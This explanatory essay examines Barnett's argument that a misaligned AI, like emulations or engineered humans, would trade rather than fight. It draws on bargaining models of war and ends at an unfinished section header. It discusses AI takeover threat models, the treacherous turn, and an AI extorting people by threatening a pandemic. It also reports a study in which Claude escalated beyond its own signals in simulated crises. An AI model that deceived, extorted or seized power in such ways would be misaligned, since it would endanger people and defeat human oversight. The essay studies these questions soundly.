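# Would advanced AI fight its creators? What brain emulations and genetically engineered humans can and cannot tell us

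## What are brain emulations and engineered humans, and why compare AI with them?

Many people in the debate over risks from advanced AI expect that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers and users do not share, would attack humanity once it was strong enough to win. The comparison argument tests this expectation on two other kinds of powerful newcomer. One is the emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain. The other is the engineered human, a person whose parents or doctors selected or edited the genome before birth to raise abilities, chiefly intelligence, far above the present range. Many who predict war with AI predict trade and compromise between these newcomers and ordinary humans (biological people who are neither emulated nor engineered). If they are right, and if the same cause applies in all three cases, misaligned AI would probably trade and compromise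 too. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett posed this challenge to readers as two questions.

No emulation of a human exists, and nobody has produced an engineered human in this strong sense, so both cases are thought experiments. The claim that either group would live in peace with everyone else is a prediction. Existing technologies still matter because they show which assumptions in the thought experiments have some support.

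### Emulations

(Other writers call emulations "uploads" or "ems".)

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a computer model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. People expect an emulation to act like the original person even in unfamiliar situations because it would reproduce the mental processes behind that person's behavior, including their motives.

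To make a brain emulation, researchers would first record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. After death, they would fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron through the images, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a wiring diagram of all the neurons and the synapses through which they signal. Modellers would write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them until the model's activity matched the recordings, and connect the model to a robotic or virtual body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements. Because slicing destroys the brain, an emulation made this way would replace its biological original rather than live alongside it.

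Being software would give such a person abilities that no human has had. The owner of enough computers could copy a trained engineer a thousand times in an afternoon, skills and memories included, so hardware, rather than births, would limit the population. An emulation would also think faster on faster hardware. At a hundred times biological speed, it would experience a century in a year. A stored backup could survive the destruction of the running copy. Whoever controlled the files, whether the emulation or someone else, could edit them and, in principle, change the emulation's memories or motives. These possibilities do not by themselves establish how copying and speed would affect the chance of conflict.

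Present work is a long way from this. The largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a fruit fly's. The map covers the male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar volume of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked 104 of the some 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

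Simulations have reached much larger numbers, but a human-scale simulation is not necessarily a copy of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team used magnetic resonance scans to set the odds that one small region connects to another, and drew the strengths of individual synapses from a statistical distribution, so the model doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. Its neurons are simple, and it cannot learn because its synapses never change. The software can regenerate a synapse from a random-number seed instead of storing it, which works only because the wiring doesn't record any particular person's life.

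The closest thing to a running emulation is again of a fly. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons, built from real wiring data, to a virtual body, which then produced several behaviours. The Decoder noted in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the company had published the brain model, which builds on earlier work, but not the new link to the body. Eon next aims to emulate a mouse within two years. Stanford researchers plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Training a model on recordings would not by itself make it an emulation in the strict sense above.

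Mapping a brain's wiring now looks more feasible than it used to. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a newer estimate of about $100 million and five years, thanks to better microscopy and AI tools that trace neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still be about $86 billion for a human brain.

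Recording activity is the harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once, even in a worm with about 300 of them, and they expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. Modellers would therefore have to infer from the structure of human neurons how they behave, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Asimov Press and the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation, both estimate that a human emulation is a few decades away. Faster AI could shorten that time, since AI tracing has already contributed to the fall in cost.

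### Engineered humans

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without changing their DNA. A couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos. A laboratory reads the genome of each, and the parents choose which to implant. To rank the embryos for a trait like intelligence, a company computes a polygenic score for each one. Researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and give each common genetic variant a small weight. The company then adds up the weights of the variants each embryo carries.

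The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo follows a simple formula:

gain = *s* × *m*(*n*)

Here *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the score among sibling embryos, in IQ points, and *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. That maximum is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each additional embryo adds less than the one before.

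In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics announced a score that predicts a 14-point IQ gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. *AI Designer Babies?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) explains that the gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, and about 5 points with five embryos. Both figures imply an *s* of about 4.6. On the same assumptions, a hundred embryos would give a little under 12 points. Few couples have close to ten embryos. *QI antes do nascimento?* (Exame, 2026) notes that many get only two or three viable ones per cycle, which would mean a gain of 3 or 4 points on Nucleus's numbers. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of only about 3 points even with ten embryos.

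There are good reasons to be cautious about the newer figures. A score can predict well in the general population partly by reflecting family wealth and upbringing, but siblings share these, so they cannot help parents choose between embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that siblings also differ less, with half as much genetic variance within a family as between families. Emily Merchant of UC Davis gives the example of a related trait, years of education, for which the latest score explains about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent among siblings.

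Nucleus tested its intelligence score on siblings and says it explains about 19 percent of the variation between them. The US advertising industry's watchdog still recommended that the company stop implying it can accurately tell parents which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection is compatible with the 19 percent figure, because choosing embryos with a score of that strength would raise their average intelligence but usually miss the smartest one in the batch. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, went further in December 2025 and concluded that clinics should not use polygenic screening for now.

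Germline editing alters the DNA in an embryo, or in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and the change passes to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin Genomics, a New York company, tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. The company is targeting inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis, where correcting a single gene could be enough. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so a large gain would require a great many accurate edits in one embryo, which nobody has come close to doing. But Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that some of the roughly 100 people at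 a meeting in Berkeley, California, hoped to engineer smarter children as well as healthier ones.

A gain of 7 points is smaller than the average gap between two siblings, which is about 12. The engineered humans in the comparison argument are far beyond that. With selection alone, a rise of 45 points would take more than six generations, or about 160 years, if each generation added another 7 points. Mass editing could make the gain per generation much larger, but children would still take as long to grow up. An embryo chosen in late 2026 will reach adulthood around 2045, after a childhood among ordinary humans.

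### AI systems

Developers train today's leading AI systems in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of numerical weights in a neural network until it becomes good at predicting the next word in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, they give the network tasks, such as fixing a program or answering a question, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The pretraining text contains a great deal of evidence about how people think and what they want. But as in the diary case, pretraining makes the network match what people write without copying the brains that wrote it. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever internal process earns a high score, whether or not it is humanlike. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the resulting motives resemble human ones.

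### What an analogy needs in order to work

Arguing by analogy means inferring that a new case will probably have the same outcome as a known case because the two are similar. The argument works only if they share the feature that produces the outcome. After a river floods a house with a red door, a neighbour can infer that her own house is at risk if it stands equally low beside the river, but not merely because its door is also red.

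The inference is harder if both houses stand equally low but only the flooded one had a broken drain, because she then needs to know whether the low ground or the drain caused the flood. The same problem arises when we compare AI with emulations and engineered humans. Emulations and engineered humans would both have human motives, and both would live in a world where trade is usually more advantageous than fighting. If they would stay peaceful because of the advantages of trade, the conclusion also applies to any AI system for which trade has the same advantages, however strange its goals. If they would stay peaceful because of their human motives, it applies only as far as AI motives resemble human ones.

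| | Emulation | Engineered human | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of motives | One person's brain | Human genes and a human childhood | Human text, then reinforcement learning |
| Copying | As fast as hardware allows | Not possible | As fast as hardware allows |
| Time to a more capable version | Depends on hardware and editing | About a generation | Months |
| Stage in late 2026 | Models of a fly's brain | Embryo selection on sale, editing in the laboratory | In wide use |

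Having two comparison cases helps a little. Someone who expects peace with engineered humans might explain it by their slow arrival or by the inability to copy them. Neither explanation applies to emulations. Anyone who also expects peace with emulations has accepted that copying and speed do not lead to war by themselves, and must point to some other feature of AI, most obviously the source of its motives, to explain why it would fight.

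### Violent takeover and peaceful loss of influence

"AI takes over" can mean two very different things. One is a violent takeover, in which AI seizes control of humanity by force and kills or oppresses people on a large scale. It can also mean a peaceful loss of influence, where the human share of wealth and power shrinks without force, possibly while living standards rise.

Humans can grow richer while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Suppose ordinary humans own all the world's wealth today. Over some decades their wealth doubles, while emulations or AI systems build so much that the total grows a hundredfold. Humans are then twice as rich as before but own 2 percent of everything, even though nobody has stolen from them. Many people would still regard this as a disaster, since a group with 2 percent of the wealth may have little say over the laws it lives under.

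People often confuse predictions of war with predictions of peaceful human decline. A forecast that emulations would outcompete ordinary humans for nearly every job is not evidence that they would start a war. The comparison argument is about violence, so someone can accept that the newcomers would prefer trade to war and still expect humans to lose control and become a small, marginal minority. Humans with 2 percent of the wealth would struggle to defend it, so a long peaceful decline could make it easy for the newcomers to seize it later. Whether they would do so depends on what had kept them peaceful until then.

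## What exactly does the comparison argument claim?

Matthew Barnett made the comparison argument in April 2024, in the comments under *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post that shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. The paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One step in the argument is that controlling humanity would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals, so a misaligned AI strong enough to take control would try to do so. Barnett disputed this step, and Dung replied in the same comments.

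Barnett and Dung disagreed partly over the word "disempowerment". Barnett pointed out that it could mean a peaceful loss of influence, in which humans receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well, or permanent poverty and oppression. He thinks the peaceful version is more or less what will happen by default, and that it would be acceptable. Dung replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction.

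He then asked readers whether genetically engineered humans would try to disempower everyone else or try to trade and compromise, and what emulations would do. Barnett reported that most people he asks predict trade and compromise in both cases, even if the engineered humans evolve into a different subspecies and the emulations' civilisation becomes vastly more powerful than ordinary humans. When he asks people who worry about AI risk why they expect AI to behave differently, they generally answer that engineered humans and emulations would share human values.

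Barnett thinks this is the wrong explanation. He appeals to the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys resources, so there is some way to divide them that both sides prefer to war. The model does not require the two sides to care about each other. Economists routinely assume that people, firms and countries are indifferent to the welfare of strangers, but their models rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs.

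Nine days later he returned to engineered humans in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts. This time he criticized the "treacherous turn", the idea that a misaligned AI will behave well while it is weak and seize power by surprise once it is strong. Engineered humans would eventually surpass everyone else in intelligence, persuasion and the ability to deceive, but Barnett argued that this alone is no reason to think they would overthrow the government. He expects them to work mostly within existing institutions. He expects misaligned AIs to do much the same by seeking legal rights, taking jobs and trading their labour for property.

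The quick take makes a weaker point than the two questions do. It gives a case where superior ability does not seem to lead to an attack, so superior ability can't be enough by itself to cause one. Someone who expects an attack from superior ability combined with inhuman motives can agree with that.

### The premises

Barnett did not number his premises, but the argument needs three:

1. Emulations and engineered humans would mostly trade and compromise with ordinary humans, even after becoming far more powerful.
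2. They would do so mainly because war is costly compared with trade, and not because they share human values.
3. War with humanity would be similarly costly for a misaligned AI.

If all three are true, a misaligned AI would mostly trade and compromise too.

The word "similarly" in premise 3 is important because any war would cause an AI some loss, even if only damaged hardware. The conclusion follows only if the loss is large enough that the AI does better by settling for a share than by taking everything.

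As a direct case for peace with AI, the argument needs all three premises to be true. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 percent sure that all three hold. Barnett mostly used the argument as a consistency challenge, which is less demanding because premise 1 only has to be something his opponents already believe. If they expect emulations and engineered humans to be peaceful but expect AI to attack, they have to reject the claim that the losses from war explain the peace, or the claim that AI would face similar losses, and give a reason. The challenge doesn't apply to someone who expects war with emulations and engineered humans as well as with AI.

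### Three ways to reject the argument

Few people have answered Barnett by predicting that emulations or engineered humans would attack. The best material for that reply is in an older paper, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which examines what might happen once people can copy emulations cheaply. Shulman describes evolutionary pressures that favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A human soldier has a strong personal reason to avoid even a war that his country would win, because he might die in it. That reason is much weaker for a copy that cares only about its group and knows that ten thousand others will carry on. Such a group might therefore lose very little, by its own standards, in a war that killed many of its members.

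Someone who takes this view can consistently fear both emulations and AI. But the view gives no reason to fear engineered humans, because nobody can copy them. A critic would need either a separate reason to expect violence from engineered humans or an explanation of why peace with them is not evidence about AI.

According to Barnett, the most common reply accepts that the human newcomers would be peaceful but attributes this to their values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has developed a version of this reply, arguing that nearly all humans have an innate drive to do what the people they respect would approve of, and that AIs may lack it. In the 2024 thread, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued more generally to Barnett that humans often go to war despite having some empathy for each other, so empathy must account for part of the peace we do have.

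Barnett answered that people presumably had empathy in 1500 as well, when war was more common, so it can't explain why the present is relatively peaceful. He suggested that greater wealth, long-distance trade or an older population might. This is a good objection to the claim that empathy caused the decline in war, but Wei Dai claimed that both periods would have had more wars without it. Similarly, if every driver already wears a seat belt, seat belts can't explain why road deaths fell last year, but deaths would still rise if people stopped wearing them. The exchange leaves open how much human peace depends on empathy, and premise 2 holds only if it doesn't depend on empathy much.

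Even if shared values do a lot to keep people peaceful, war with AI does not follow. Barnett observed that humans are at best partially aligned with random strangers, and that the same could easily be true of AIs trained on human writing. A critic therefore has to show that AI would lack the particular values that make people peaceful, not just that it would lack some of our values, since strangers lack some of them too.

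One can also accept that the losses from war keep human groups at peace but deny that they would restrain AI. Wei Dai gave a reason for this too. Each side will refuse a settlement that is worse than what it expects to get by fighting. If the AI side thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning and humans think they have a 50 percent chance, their demands add up to almost one and a half times what there is to divide. No split will satisfy them unless both expect the fighting to be very destructive. Barnett accepted that such a war is plausible, with a chance of perhaps more than 10 percent, but not that it is the default. He noted that humans also misjudge their chances against each other, yet at any given time the vast majority of people are not in a war zone.

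In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein gives reasons to expect humans and AI to misjudge each other more badly than human groups do. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and interpreting how they work, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently. He also considers commitment problems especially likely, where an acceptable deal might exist but one side could not trust the other to keep it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how fear alone could start a war. If humans expect AI to gain the upper hand, and AI expects humans to shut it down, each may have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

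The size of the power gap is another reason for doubt, although Barnett thinks the bargaining model holds despite differences in power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans as influencing AI through the resources they provide, such as labour and chips, and through the harm they can do to it. But an AI that could make its own chips and withstand anything humans did to it would have little to lose from a conflict. Peace might still be slightly better for it than war, but the deal it offered humans would be very poor.

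*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* takes the more hopeful side.

In that 2025 paper, a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. In one version of the model, it takes some, but not all, of what people make. In another, people make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to survive. That threat works only while human output is worth stealing, and it would stop working if AI could produce the same things more cheaply itself. An AI that regularly took part of what people make would also be less cooperative than the trade and compromise that Barnett predicts.

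### Does the case for AI takeover prove too much?

Barnett brought in the two human cases to support a wider objection. The usual argument that AI will seize power starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with certain things, such as money, power and staying switched on. Barnett objects that the same reasoning leads to conclusions we know to be false. For example, large countries are powerful and their goals differ from everyone else's, but they do not constantly try to take over the world.

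*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) had already made a similar objection by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, can do far more than any individual, and seek power. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Grace acknowledged that this may be because corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. But if those are the reasons, anyone making the argument about AI has to add the premise that AI lacks these limits, and defend it.

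She also questioned whether taking over the world is a sensible way to pursue most goals. Ruling the universe might help her find romance, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that she never considers it. She agreed that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her. But how much easier is an empirical question, and we can't answer it just by observing that power is generally useful.

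Barnett argued against the obvious objection that no human group could take over the world even if it wanted to. He said we can easily pick out groups that control more than 99 percent of all wealth and resources, such as everyone outside Iceland. If the members of that group united around the goal, they could certainly take control of Iceland. They don't, he said, largely because they are not coordinated as a group, and AIs might not be either.

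This example supports the comparison argument less than it seems to. The rest of the world would lose very little by conquering Iceland, so the losses from war can't be the main reason Iceland is safe. Barnett attributes its safety to a lack of coordination, which is different from premise 2. Whether his explanation applies to AI depends on how well AI systems would coordinate, and a million copies of one model might coordinate much more easily than eight billion people do. Barnett also argues that division would protect us because the ability needed to take over the world rises as technology improves, just as owning a gun gives little power to someone whose neighbours all have guns. A very smart AI in a world full of very smart AIs would face many others with a stake in stopping it.

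Dung did not find the appeal to humans very persuasive. He asked Barnett to imagine a human agent who is unified, powerful enough to succeed, and completely indifferent to the freedom and welfare of everyone else. He thought it plausible that such an agent would try to take control of humanity, often with terrible results such as extinction. He thought the outcome would be hard to predict if the agent were divided or cared somewhat about others.

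This is a good answer to the charge of proving too much. Countries and corporations contain many people with different aims, most of whom care at least a little about others, so they do not meet Dung's conditions. But the answer also narrows his original claim. Showing that power is useful is no longer enough, and he needs to show that some future AI would be powerful, unified and completely indifferent to us. His answer leaves the outcome uncertain for an AI that cared about people a little, or for many AIs with conflicting goals.

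Dung thinks the important difference is whether an agent cares about other people. His imagined agent is human, so he does not think being human is enough to keep an agent peaceful. He could therefore expect peace with most emulations and engineered humans while still fearing one that had no concern for anyone else.

### How much weight can the intuitions bear?

Premise 1 rests on very little evidence. Barnett was reporting his experience of asking people, and he did not say how many he asked, who they were or exactly what he told them. They may have been mostly people who discuss AI risk online. Nobody seems to have put the two questions to a proper sample since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that does not show whether they would trust an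 emulation.

The wording of the questions could also affect the answers. People have to choose between "disempower" and "trade and compromise", but a group might trade peacefully for a century and end up in complete control. Someone who expects that could reasonably give either answer. A better survey would ask each person how likely a violent takeover would be by emulations, by engineered humans and by misaligned AI, given the same advantage in power, and why their answers differ if they do. Barnett's challenge would apply only to people who gave low probabilities for the human cases and a high one for AI.

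Even a clear result would mainly show what people believe. That would be enough for the consistency challenge, which starts from the beliefs of the people it is aimed at. It would add little to the direct case for peace with AI, since nobody has met an emulation or a vastly more intelligent engineered human, and people's guesses about them could easily be wrong.

Barnett himself warned against relying on comparisons like these in a January 2024 essay, three months before he posed the two questions. He criticised most of the analogies in the AI risk debate, complaining that people treat them as arguments and choose them for the picture they evoke. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that comparisons can support a forecast if someone gathers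 all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and counts how often each outcome occurred.

The two human cases fail that test, because they have no track record for estimating a frequency and a pessimist could choose colonial armies instead. Still, Barnett was not contradicting himself. He was challenging his opponents' consistency, so he was right to choose emulations and engineered humans because his opponents already expected peace with them. His evidence that AI would be peaceful was supposed to come from the theory of war. The quick take is closer to what he had criticised, because it compares engineered humans with AI without showing that the two are alike in the relevant way. He did warn readers, though, that he was listing his views and not defending them at length.

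Readers of the essay replied that Barnett had used an analogy himself when he described future AIs as born into our society to fill human-shaped roles, which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument. Readers also replied that people should judge an analogy by the particular point it supports, as with the two houses by the river. A critic of the comparison argument therefore has to show that the difference between a copied brain and a trained network changes how damaging war would be, or how willing each would be to fight.

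### Later uses

In November 2025, Barnett returned to engineered humans in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with his cofounders at the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no chance to correct a mistake. Barnett and his cofounders replied that many generations of genetic engineering could also produce people able to defeat everyone else easily, yet nobody would say that we had only one try at making genetic engineering safe. They argued that the engineered humans would pass through many intermediate stages, during which people could watch for problems and adjust, and they expect AI to pass through intermediate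 stages too.

This use of the comparison concerns how much time people would have to learn, so it depends heavily on how quickly capabilities advance. Each stage of genetic engineering would last about a generation, while developers now release more capable AI systems every few months. The argument also requires the intermediate stages to be informative. People could learn a lot from slightly enhanced humans if greater intelligence left their motives largely unchanged. They would learn less from a weak AI that behaved well because it was weak, a possibility known as the treacherous turn.

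Barnett and colleagues also posed a new consistency challenge to Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour enhancing human intelligence. The three argued that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans should be too. One critic replied that superintelligent humans would be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts. That reply disputes whether AIs would be morally similar to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this too, since they expect AI to have preferences very different from ours, so they can accept the argument without changing their minds. The 2024 argument was more ambitious because it was supposed to hold even for an AI whose values were nothing like human ones.

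## Why would groups with different goals bargain rather than fight, and when do they fail?

Barnett's second premise, that groups stay peaceful mainly to avoid the losses of war, comes from political science, above all from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon pointed out that war destroys things both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. To explain a war, we therefore need to know what stopped the two sides from making a deal, not only that a country wanted some territory and thought it could win.

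He gave the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. On average a fight is worth $30 to each person, so neither will accept less than that. But any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

### Which deals both sides prefer to war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, used a version in which war destroys a fraction of whatever the two sides are fighting over. Let A be a newcomer, such as a misaligned AI, facing ordinary humans. A wins a war with probability *p*, war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. On average, fighting gives the two sides these shares of the original pot:

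A: *p*(1 − *d*)

Humans: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

A will refuse any share smaller than *p*(1 − *d*). Humans will refuse any deal that leaves them less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the most they will let A have is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if A's share lies in this range:

*p*(1 − *d*) < A's share < *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*

The width of the range is *d*, the amount war would have destroyed. As long as war destroys something, there is some deal both sides prefer to war, however strong A is. This is why Barnett says the model is robust to differences in power and values.

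But the deal may be a bad one for humans:

| A's chance of winning | Share of the pot that war destroys | Humans' share in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1% to 2% |

How the two sides bargain determines where the deal falls within the range. In Powell's simplest game, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In the second row, humans would get 20.8 percent if they made that offer and 0.8 percent if A did. In the third row, humans do badly even if they make the offer.

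Values also affect how much each side loses by fighting. Fearon measured each side's losses relative to what it hoped to gain, so the same physical damage is a smaller loss to a side that cares more about winning. The groups of copied emulations that Shulman describes might hardly count the deaths of their members as a loss. In Fearon's model, the two sides don't have to care about each other, but A must dislike what war would do to A. The losses from war are therefore less separate from values than Barnett's contrast between those losses and shared values suggests.

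Fearon assumed that the sides can divide the prize finely and that neither likes all-or-nothing gambles. Powell showed that a better option than war exists even without these assumptions, because the sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. But the loser would have to accept the result. An AI that was 99 percent sure of winning a war would have little reason to hand over the prize after losing the lottery.

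### When the deal is extortion

Steven Byrnes criticized Barnett's use of Fearon in a December 2024 comment on Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He imagined an AI in a business contract with people who were managing their part of it badly. The AI would expect its wealth to double if a pandemic killed them, and it would be willing to start one despite a 40 percent chance of being caught. On Fearon's reasoning, both sides would do better if the AI agreed not to start a pandemic in return for twice its present wealth. Byrnes pointed out that most people would call this extortion.

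He also doubted that the extortion would prevent pandemics. An AI might be able to release a pathogen secretly without being able to threaten its release openly. If people paid, the same AI or another one could come back five minutes later with a much larger demand.

As AIs became stronger, they would lose less in a war and people would have less to offer them, so the terms would get worse for people. Byrnes's last stage is a "deal" in which people die painlessly if they don't resist, and the AIs take everything. In the formula, both ends of the human range likewise approach zero as *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0.

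Barnett replied that extortion could happen, but he didn't expect it to leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He thought AIs would produce so much that even a poor deal could give people a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view.

The reply works if the pot grows faster than the human share shrinks. Suppose AI makes the pot a hundred times as large as everything people have today. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the pot, a bargain would leave people with between 0.8 and 20.8 times what they have now. If the AI's chance were 99.9 percent and war would destroy only 0.1 percent, they would get between a tenth and a fifth of what they have now.

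*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* more formally compares people's welfare under a peaceful deal with their welfare before AI. In its model, if AI makes resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people need only 1 percent of them to be as well off as before. But an AI that needed nothing from people and didn't care about them would concede that 1 percent only if it would lose more than 1 percent of its potential output in a conflict. The more capable the AI, the harder it is for people to do that much damage. People could also lose things they already had if negotiations failed, so they might accept a deal that left them worse off than before AI existed.

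Barnett also argued that the weaker people become, the less reason AIs will have to harm them. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a motive to attack them. This argument is a good reason to expect peace from an AI that would harm people only if they stood in its way. It is less reassuring if people own things the AI wants, and a comfortable retirement for eight billion people would take a lot of land and energy.

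The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks it doesn't apply to a conflict as unequal as that between people and the ants whose hills they step on, because the stronger side's losses from fighting fall towards zero. The formula still gives a range of deals in such a conflict, but a tiny one. Negotiating a deal and checking that the other side keeps it also take resources, and if they take more than war would destroy, the stronger side has no reason to negotiate. Barnett is right that a large difference in power doesn't refute the model, but it can remove most of the protection that the weaker side would get from bargaining.

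### When the sides disagree about who would win

So far both sides have agreed on *p*. If each is optimistic about its own chances, their minimum demands can add up to more than the whole pot. No deal will satisfy both if

A's estimate of *p* − humans' estimate of *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*)

If war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than 25 percentage points. In Wei Dai's example, the AI puts its chance at 99 percent and humans put it at 50 percent, a gap of 49 points. The AI would insist on at least 79.2 percent of the pot and humans on at least 40 percent, which adds up to more than 100 percent. With those estimates, a deal would be possible only if both sides expected war to destroy at least about a third of the pot.

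Two sides that disagree about who would win a war have a reason to share what they know. Fearon argued that fully rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if the two sides still disagree, something must be stopping them from sharing it. One obstacle is that both have an incentive to bluff, so each has a reason to doubt the other. Another is that revealing a military advantage can destroy it.

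Both obstacles were present before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need for serious concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them how strong it was, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

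An AI that had found a way to shut down a country's power grid would have the same problem. Demonstrating the attack would convince people, but engineers would then fix the flaw. A side can also make a threat believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising an army, but Fearon noted that such steps can themselves lead to war.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some evidence on how well AI signals predict AI actions. Language models played through simulated nuclear crises, announcing their intentions and then choosing what to do. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels they matched 27 percent of the time, and Claude went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude in minor disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in serious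 ones. The models were playing a game, though, and might act differently in a real crisis.

Goldstein gives many reasons why humans and AI would disagree about *p*. They have never fought a war that either side could learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Many people may also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, and so treat human victory as certain.

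Barnett saw no reason why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one would make war more likely. In the thread under Leong's post, Dai answered that people can calibrate their beliefs against a long record of human wars, but have no such record for AI. The formula supports Dai. If the AI's estimate of 99 percent is exactly right, human error accounts for the entire 49-point gap, but the gap still rules out a deal, since a perfectly rational AI wouldn't accept half the pot just because its opponent was overconfident.

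Engineered humans would cause much less confusion about their strength. They would have ordinary bodies and use familiar weapons, and everyone else would have watched them grow up. People could count their soldiers, though they might underestimate what a very intelligent general could do.

Emulations fall in between. Ordinary humans would understand how an emulation reasons, and both sides would interpret evidence in similar ways. But there would be no earlier war to learn from, and it might be hard to tell how many copies were running or how fast. Someone could therefore expect peace with emulations and war with AI because of this difference, without assuming anything about whether either group cares about people.

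### When power is shifting

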